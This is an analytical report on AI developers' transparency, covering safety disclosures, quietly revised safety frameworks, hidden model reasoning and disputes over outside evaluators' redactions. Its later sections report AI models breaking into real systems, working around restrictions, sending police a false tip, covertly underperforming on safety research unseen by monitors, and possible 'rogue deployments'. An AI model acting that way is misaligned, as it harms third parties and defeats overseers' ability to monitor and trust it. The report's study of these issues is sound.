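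Developers publish tests of their models' capabilities far more often than tests of their risks. At release, 12 of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests. Three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help injured customers to sue. Companies that publish only the capability results are acting like Milgrom's salesman, who picks his most favourable facts.

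System cards can also become less detailed from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned offenders. The card for o3, a later model, has much less on enforcement, and mentions that the model can refuse some requests for images. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

The length of a company's disclosures is a poor measure of changes in its transparency. Companies' reports to the index have grown much longer since 2023, mainly because the researchers asked for self-contained answers, and some of the extra text only explains why a company won't answer. A longer system card may also disclose no more than a shorter one.

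Published safety results are rarer still in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, first reported by Reuters. The count covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of these models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

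The companies may have run tests privately. The count also weights every release equally, so a company that publishes results for its main model but not for a dozen later variants could look worse than one that releases a single model. The count doesn't show that companies have become less transparent, because it is a single total for the whole period and most of these companies never made a practice of publishing results.

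### Weakened pledges and fuller frameworks

In July 2026, NPR reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols" (Iowa Public Radio, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The story covered Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

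Dropping a pledge to pause doesn't in itself make a company less transparent, because the pledge concerns conduct rather than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found some improvement in disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, although some of the frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. These were the three companies' best grades in any category.

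Companies have also become more willing to answer the institute's questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies completed the institute's survey for the first time in late 2025. Five of the nine completed it in 2026. Their participation in the Stanford index has declined by contrast, perhaps because the index requires more information than the survey. The survey's 34 questions are mostly about whistleblower protection, outside testing and safety practices, and the answers would be of little use to a rival trying to copy a model.

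The grades depend on the judgement of people with strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. These criticisms apply less to the finding on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a pledge.

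### Silent revisions

Such comparisons take a lot of work, so most readers rely on the company's own summary of what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how reliable these summaries are. Zhu collected every available public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across their 12 revisions, checking what happened to each commitment in the next version and whether the company's summary mentioned it.

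A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who or what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company, or what would trigger it. Eight of the 12 revisions came with a changelog or an announcement, and these eight contained 392 material changes:

| How the company's account treated the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
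| Mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what changed | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

If only the last group counts as silent, which is the lenient standard, the rate is 30%. The strict standard also includes the second group, which raises the rate to 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an illustration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised in its framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version made this access discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

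Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy of its Responsible Scaling Policy that shows every edit, but it did not do so for version 3.0, the largest revision. Its announcement explained at length the most controversial change, which loosened the commitments that bound Anthropic regardless of what other companies did. But the announcement did not mention a smaller change, which dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

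Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to 48%. We can't tell from these counts whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because one promise to halt training may matter more than ten promises to write reports.

On the strict standard, companies did not announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The unannounced share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Companies may have concealed weakenings deliberately, but that would not explain the unannounced strengthenings. People who write changelogs tend to summarise themes, and may be keener to describe a new safeguard than a relaxed one. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

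The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round. Claude models then did all the independent checks, even though Anthropic's own policy was among the documents. They mostly agreed with Zhu on which changes were material and which weakened a commitment, but agreed less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. This disagreement affects the strict rate much more than the lenient one. Both rates also fell when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

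We also can't tell from Zhu's figures whether companies have become worse at reporting their revisions. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before 2026 and 67% for the five since, a difference too small to mean much with so few revisions. But there is no sign of improvement, even though a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to justify material changes.

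## Did the reasons AI companies gave predict what they kept disclosing?

The reasons AI companies gave only partly predicted their later conduct, and the openly commercial reasons predicted it best. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that giving models away didn't cost Meta any revenue. By 2026 Meta had launched its best model with closed weights and was charging for access to it. OpenAI's principles predicted its conduct less well. It once promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but later withheld the details of GPT-4, mainly because of competition.

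Some of these cases concern openness (publishing weights) and others concern transparency, but companies have given similar reasons for both.

### OpenAI's research

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015 and gave public-benefit reasons for openness. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) aimed to create value "for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. A few years later, its mission page went further: "We will not keep information private for private benefit." This promise is closer to a duty, because it rules out self-interest as an excuse for secrecy. The only exception OpenAI foresaw was for safety.

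The founders also had a more practical motive. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote in an email that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On 2 January 2016, 22 days after the founding statement, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk, Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

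This exchange became public in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) quoted it in a post responding to Musk's lawsuit. In the body of the post, OpenAI cut the quotation short before the words about recruitment, but VentureBeat quoted the full sentence from the released emails. Anyone who had read the email in 2016 could have predicted OpenAI's later secrecy better than someone who had read only the founding statement.

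OpenAI gave the public some warning in its 2018 charter, where it wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It didn't mention competition as a reason to publish less.

By 2023 OpenAI was in a very different position. It had concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, more than it thought it could raise as a non-profit, and had later set up a for-profit arm. ChatGPT's success had then given it a product worth copying. In March 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that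 safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023).

The charter correctly predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but was wrong about the main reason. The decision also looks like a clear breach of the promise on the mission page, unless OpenAI's success counts as a public benefit. Its leaders may well have believed that it did. They said in the charter that they would need "substantial resources" to fulfil their mission, and a developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can easily conclude that humanity is better off if it wins. But by that reasoning, keeping almost any profitable secret would count as a public benefit.

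The other half of the charter's forecast was more accurate. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 that covered risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Sincere concern for the public would explain why it disclosed the risks and hid the methods, but so would self-interest, because a list of risks is of little use to rivals.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the last version dropped every reference to safety. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". Its founding statement has also been reworded. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the statement on the day it was published, including a sentence that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website, still dated 2015, has only "as possible". The edit may be innocent, and it makes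 the commitment to wide distribution sound firmer, but comparing OpenAI's conduct with its founding statement requires an old copy.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) promised transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new principles include no promise to publish research.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for several months because it was worried about misuse. After that it published no weights for a language model until August 2025. Altman had signalled the change that January, when answering a question about releasing weights in an online question session. He said he thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history", but that not all of his colleagues agreed and a new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

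Openness had become more valuable to OpenAI than it had been for years. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful open model. Industry insiders gave Fortune (2025) two further explanations: business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and OpenAI's lead over its competitors had narrowed.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives mostly public-benefit reasons for the release: open models would help small organisations and emerging markets, speed up research, and spread AI built in the US on "democratic" lines. These reasons would have applied equally in 2023, so they can't explain why OpenAI released the models in 2025.

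The release also gave away very little that a competitor could use, although anyone could now run the models on their own computers. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept the training data and methods behind its best models secret. According to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI deliberately built the open models from components that were already public knowledge.

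OpenAI did disclose more about risk. It retrained the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and published what the retrained versions could do. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method.

### Meta's open models

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He argued that openness helps safety because outsiders can scrutinise the models. He also argued that releasing the Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This company-benefit reason was unusually informative, because a reader could infer from it that Meta might become less open if it started selling access.

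A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, though it said it hoped to open later versions. At first only selected partners could build on Muse Spark, which made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, as Fortune (2026) points out. By August people were paying for access, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, so the premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer held.

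Then Meta changed course again. On 10 August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. Oman Observer, however, reported that Muse Spark would stay closed. Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, arguing against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. He also asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models, and Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted them to be the best in the world.

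Safety doesn't explain this sequence very well. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. If Meta had closed its models mainly because it feared what they could do, it is odd that it started reopening them so soon after the hack. Rivalry with Chinese open models fits the timing better, and Patience sees the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. However, Muse Glimmer is fairly small, and Meta announced a new independent board structure for release decisions, so it may have judged the danger to be manageable.

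Meta disclosed more about risk with its closed model, Muse Spark, than with Llama 4. Anyone could download Llama 4's weights, but Meta published no technical report for it. For Muse Spark, Meta summarised its tests for dangerous capabilities, run before and after it applied safeguards, and referred readers to a separate safety report for the full results. Someone who measured transparency by open weights would have recorded the change from Llama 4 to Muse Spark only as a loss of transparency.

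### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the working and hid the original. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the working for signs of misbehaviour.

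The last reason is the least obvious. If a company trains a model to keep its written reasoning presentable, the model may learn to leave out anything that would reveal misbehavior. OpenAI preferred not to train the reasoning at all, so it might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see. The competitive reason is that a rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning, a form of copying known as distillation.

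DeepSeek's model, released in January 2025, showed its full reasoning. In the question session where Altman talked about the wrong side of history, OpenAI's head of product, Kevin Weil, said that showing everything would lead to distillation but that users wanted to see more. About a week later, OpenAI began showing fuller summaries for its o3-mini model, which brought it closer to DeepSeek's practice, but it still withheld the raw text.

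Google and Anthropic, by contrast, began by showing their models' full working. Google let developers read the raw working of Gemini 2.5 Pro until May 2025, when it switched to summaries. Developers complained that they could no longer see why their applications went wrong. Anthropic displayed the full working of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) listed users' trust and alignment research among the reasons, but called the feature a research preview and warned that people might use the working to get past the model's safeguards. With its Claude 4 models that May, Anthropic began to summarise the longest working. It said this would affect about 5% of cases and that customers who needed the full text could contact its sales team.

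By the end of May 2025, all three companies were summarising at least some of their models' reasoning, whatever they had said at the start. The risks of copying and misuse, which all three faced, predicted this outcome better than their stated reasons did. Anthropic had at least told users that the feature might not last.

Users may have lost less than it seems, because a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable account of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour, which is why OpenAI wanted to monitor it.

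The gpt-oss models help to separate OpenAI's reasons. Developers can see the models' full chain of thought, which OpenAI hopes researchers will use to build monitoring systems. But OpenAI tells developers not to show it to the users of their applications, because it may contain false or harmful content. OpenAI tried to keep the raw text from the general public even where competition mattered least, which suggests that its concern about users was more than a cover for the commercial reason. It had little choice about giving researchers access, because anyone who runs an open model can read everything the model writes.

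### A late model card

Google researchers were among those who proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), partly to stop people from using models for unsuitable purposes. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new models they released to the public.

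On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, calling it its most intelligent model. Within a week it was offering the model free to everyone. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a short card that included no results under its own safety framework. It published a fuller version on 28 April.

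Google relied on a narrow reading of "release", under which a model that millions of people could use did not yet count as released. It never said the public had lost its claim to the information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking similar commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Google replied that it was meeting them. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

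The most likely reason Google's incentives changed is the pace of competition, since a rival may take the lead while Google works on a report. Google eventually published the results, so its commitment or the criticism had some effect. But a safety report is most useful to people still deciding whether to use a model, and this one reached them late.

### Disclosures that embarrassed the discloser

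Companies also publish things that make them look bad. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, rather than blaming the misconfiguration alone, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

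In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

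In November, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it hadn't found the exact cause.

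Fear of exposure could explain much of Anthropic's candour. The owners of a hacked system may find traces of the attack, and one of the models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A company that expects the story to come out has good reason to tell it first. Fear of exposure is a weaker explanation for disclosing the false tip, which the police system had marked as spam. It hardly explains OpenAI's report at all, because outsiders couldn't have run the same comparison on the company's internal research tasks. An employee might have leaked the result, but that is a much smaller risk than a victim finding evidence of an attack in its server logs.

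Legal duty also seems an incomplete explanation. Developers must report some serious incidents to the authorities, but such a rule doesn't require them to publish an account of a model's reasoning during a break-in.

Reputation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for caution, so its disclosures may have been good for business over several years. If so, they don't pass the counterfactual test.

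Principle may also explain the disclosures, especially OpenAI's report. Other developers can use that report to check their own models for the same fault, and OpenAI said in 2018 that it would share more safety research. The three candid reports are evidence that companies sometimes disclose bad news, but we can't tell how often, because only the companies know what they found and decided not to publish.

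### The cases compared

| Case | Reason given beforehand | Change in payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research methods | Benefit to everyone, with no secrecy for private benefit | It needed billions of dollars and had a product worth copying | Withheld for GPT-4 in 2023 |
| OpenAI's open weights | AI should be widely distributed | DeepSeek's success, customer demand and a narrower lead | Resumed in 2025, with few secrets given away |
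| Meta's open weights | Good for developers, the world and Meta, at no cost to revenue | Meta began to sell access, then faced Chinese open models | Closed in April 2026, partly reopened in August |
| Anthropic's display of reasoning | Users' trust and alignment research | Risk of copying and misuse | Summaries of the longest reasoning from May 2025 |
| Google's model card | Informing users, and a public commitment | Faster competition | 22 days late and thin, then fuller |
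| OpenAI's safety findings | Sharing safety research would become more important | Results became embarrassing | Published in November 2026 |

Meta's case fits the erosion hypothesis well. Its stated reason depended on a benefit to the company, and its openness shrank and grew with that benefit. OpenAI's handling of its research counts against the hypothesis, at least the version about stated reasons. The company had explicitly ruled out secrecy for private benefit, yet its research didn't stay public once secrecy became valuable. Its handling of safety findings supports the hypothesis, since it published them for a public-benefit reason it had given eight years earlier, even though doing so somewhat hurt its image. The tally is weak evidence because there are so few cases and each is open to more than one reading. These cases are also famous partly because the companies had made memorable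 promises, so the sample would miss a company that quietly kept a dull one.

The tally also depends on whether we count reinterpreting a principle as keeping it. OpenAI can say that it never abandoned openness, because "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI and not the science. Google can say that it published its card on time, because the period for publishing it had not yet begun. Principles hardly ever fail if we accept such readings, but if we count them as erosion, the principled disclosures here did little better than the commercial ones.

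We can judge a reinterpretation partly by whether the company announced it before it became convenient. Sutskever's reading of "open" dates from 2016, so he didn't invent it to excuse the secrecy around GPT-4. But he gave it in a private email, while researchers deciding whether to join OpenAI could read only the public version. In its charter, OpenAI warned the public five years before GPT-4 that it expected to publish less, but the reason it gave was safety, not the competition that Sutskever later put first.

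In these cases, the type of harm a disclosure could do to the company is a better predictor of whether it continued than the type of reason the company gave. Companies stopped or limited disclosures that would have helped a rival copy them, including GPT-4's training methods and the raw reasoning, whether they had appealed to principle, trust or the public good. They were more willing to publish information that was merely embarrassing. The economic models predict roughly this for a company that discloses for its own benefit, because embarrassment fades and can even earn the company some credit for honesty, while a rival can keep using a training method once it has learned it.

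## Does public safety give a more durable reason to disclose?

Public safety gives a company a more durable reason to disclose than sales do, because people still need to know about a danger after customers have stopped asking about it. But safety can also be a reason for secrecy, if the information would help attackers or speed up a dangerous race between developers. Outsiders then have to work out whether the company is protecting the public or itself, and the company's explanation is often consistent with either motive.

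### The case for publishing the evidence

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of these claims are too vague to verify. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark only because it learned in training to game it. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence about risk and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

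Publication would help rival companies learn from each other. Companies can't agree on shared safety standards until they know each other's methods well enough to try them, and competitors find it socially and legally awkward to share details in private. Researchers already read other companies' system cards to learn how those companies train and monitor their models, but Cotra says the cards rarely give enough detail.

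Scientists outside the industry could also take part. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they would gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably trade off speed and safety differently.

Finally, readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a lenient one, so a company can get away with hiring the most lenient evaluator it can find.

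None of these benefits depends on disclosure making money for the company. Helping rivals would normally be a reason not to disclose, so Cotra's argument gives companies a reason to publish some of the information that a self-interested company would most want to withhold.

### Internal use and readable reasoning

Companies usually publish safety information when they release a model. A company can therefore delay disclosure by delaying the release, even while its own staff use the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed whole companies, whether or not they had a release coming. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in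 which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against countermeasures.

METR proposes that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of internal model use. With a fixed schedule, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house, and it would have a reason to improve its monitoring before the next assessment.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, and publish the results in system cards. Some kinds of training may improve a model's performance while making its reasoning harder to follow. If companies had to publish measurements of both performance and monitorability, readers could see when this had happened, and companies would have some reason to avoid such training.

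This incentive is weaker if only an evaluator sees the information. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic how much training might have put pressure on its models' written reasoning. But METR could not publish the company's answers to its main questionnaire, so customers and rivals had little to compare with other companies' practices.

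### Why this reason should last longer

The calculation from the law firm example shows why a public-benefit reason should outlast a company-benefit one. Suppose that publishing a method for monitoring AI agents costs a developer $2 million, brings in $3 million from customers who care about safety, and prevents $5 million of harm to other people. A purely self-interested developer publishes because it gains $1 million, but stops if those customers lose interest. A developer that values a dollar of other people's benefit at 50 cents would publish even without that revenue, because it counts the prevented harm as worth $2.5 million, more than the $2 million cost.

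The public's stake may also grow as models become more capable. The same monitoring failure that wastes an afternoon with one model could let a more capable model attack another company. By contrast, a customer choosing between two equally good chatbots may care less about safety reports each year as they become routine.

But a public-benefit reason can fail in two ways. If the cost of publishing rises to $3 million, perhaps because rivals have learned to copy the method, it exceeds the $2.5 million at which the developer values the public benefit. And if the method helps attackers so much that publishing it does more harm than good, concern for the public becomes a reason not to publish. A company-benefit reason can also become a reason not to publish, but a company that stays silent to protect its profits can't easily claim to be acting in the public interest.

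### When safety recommends secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to cover source code, research, data, safety techniques, capabilities and a developer's goals. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but worried about what would happen later, when developers came close to building very advanced AI.

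Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead of its rivals. It can spend nine months making its system safe and still finish first. If it publishes its research and the rivals get to within two months of it, it would lose its lead by doing the same nine months of safety work. It may skip the work, or a less careful rival may overtake it.

Bostrom therefore thought that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but that openness about source code, research and possibly capabilities could tighten the race. He also recognised the danger that secrecy could leave a small group in control of a powerful technology.

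AI companies do nearly the reverse of what this analysis suggests. The Stanford index found that they publish tests of capabilities far more often than tests of risks, which the desire for sales can explain but fear of a race can't. Secrecy about training methods is harder to interpret because fear of a race and fear of competition are both reasons for it. OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4.

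### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators seem to offer a way around the problem, because a company can show them secrets and let them publish their conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with their talks with evaluators.

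The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators who would work inside their offices might later take what they learned to a rival. Proposed precautions included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two AI companies at once. Another person told Reuters that what a company considers its crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

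*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this picture. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators were free to tell readers when the cuts were large. Both people familiar with the talks said that the two companies had demanded strict control until at least 5 October. One of these people added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

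Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant information itself, and here it gave two separate reasons: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

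Evaluators want to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, but they depend on the companies for access. METR acknowledges this tension. None of the four companies in its study could veto the final report, and METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise its own private information, or leave the study without an announcement, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them, partly to maintain good working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

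### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, these arrangements produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up matters for safety because AI that helps to build better AI could improve faster than people can test or control it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

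Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

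The safety argument for these redactions is reasonable. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic had shared, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and forecasts for a future model. Rivals could use this information to decide where to spend money, which could make the race closer, according to Bostrom's analysis. Anthropic had also been calling on developers to slow down together, so its stated concern about speeding up rivals was at least consistent with its public position.

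But keeping rivals behind makes the race safer only if the leader uses its lead to be careful. A company that withholds its methods gets the commercial benefit of secrecy even if it carries on at twice its old pace. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which counts in their favour. To judge those reports, an outsider would need to know how much they had slowed down, and the companies may redact that.

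The missing evidence also limits what outside scientists can contribute. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A scientist with a different background might have interpreted it differently, so readers lost more by seeing only the conclusion than they would have if the evidence had pointed clearly to one conclusion.

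The amount of redaction does not show that Anthropic had become less transparent. A year earlier, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and found the redactions relatively small and reasonable, but Anthropic had written that report itself. In 2026 METR wrote its own assessment after seeing much more private data, so there were more secrets to remove. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

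### Telling a safety redaction from a commercial one

In late November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redactions had removed information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off.

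White may well be right that both reasons apply, because a secret that would help a rival catch up is worth money. If so, scrutiny won't reveal a single "real" reason. It is more useful to look at the kinds of information for which the two reasons would lead to different decisions about disclosure.

| Information | What public safety recommends | What the company's own interest recommends |
|---|---|---|
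| A way past a model's safeguards | Withhold, at least until repaired | Withhold |
| A training method that makes models more capable | Probably withhold | Withhold |
| A good method for monitoring or controlling models | Usually publish | Withhold if rivals would benefit |
| Evidence that a model is close to a danger threshold | Publish | Withhold if it would alarm customers or regulators |
| An impressive capability score | Unclear, because it may spur rivals on | Publish |

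How a company handles the first two kinds of information reveals little about its motives. But if it also withholds monitoring methods and alarming results while advertising its capability scores, safety is a poor explanation for its secrecy. We can apply the counterfactual test here too, by asking whether the company would still keep the secret if doing so were bad for business.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a small test of this kind. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim less confidently, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's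 main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Admitting this uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped a rival train a model, but it mattered for judging the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have left the uncertainty out to keep a public summary simple, and it evidently did not stop METR from drawing attention to the problem three months later. Still, the public version erred in the company's favor.

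### Ways to check a redaction

The easiest remedy is to describe what a company has removed. METR's table shows readers which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, so they don't mistake a redacted report for a complete one. A description could also include a separate reason for each cut, so that a company couldn't hide an embarrassing result behind a general appeal to safety. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret, and a reader who knows that a graph is missing still can't check whether METR read it correctly.

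Regulators or legislators could instead receive the full text in confidence. Byrne (2026) replied to Anthropic's refusal the same day, accepting that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but not from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the US, Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress should ask for the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

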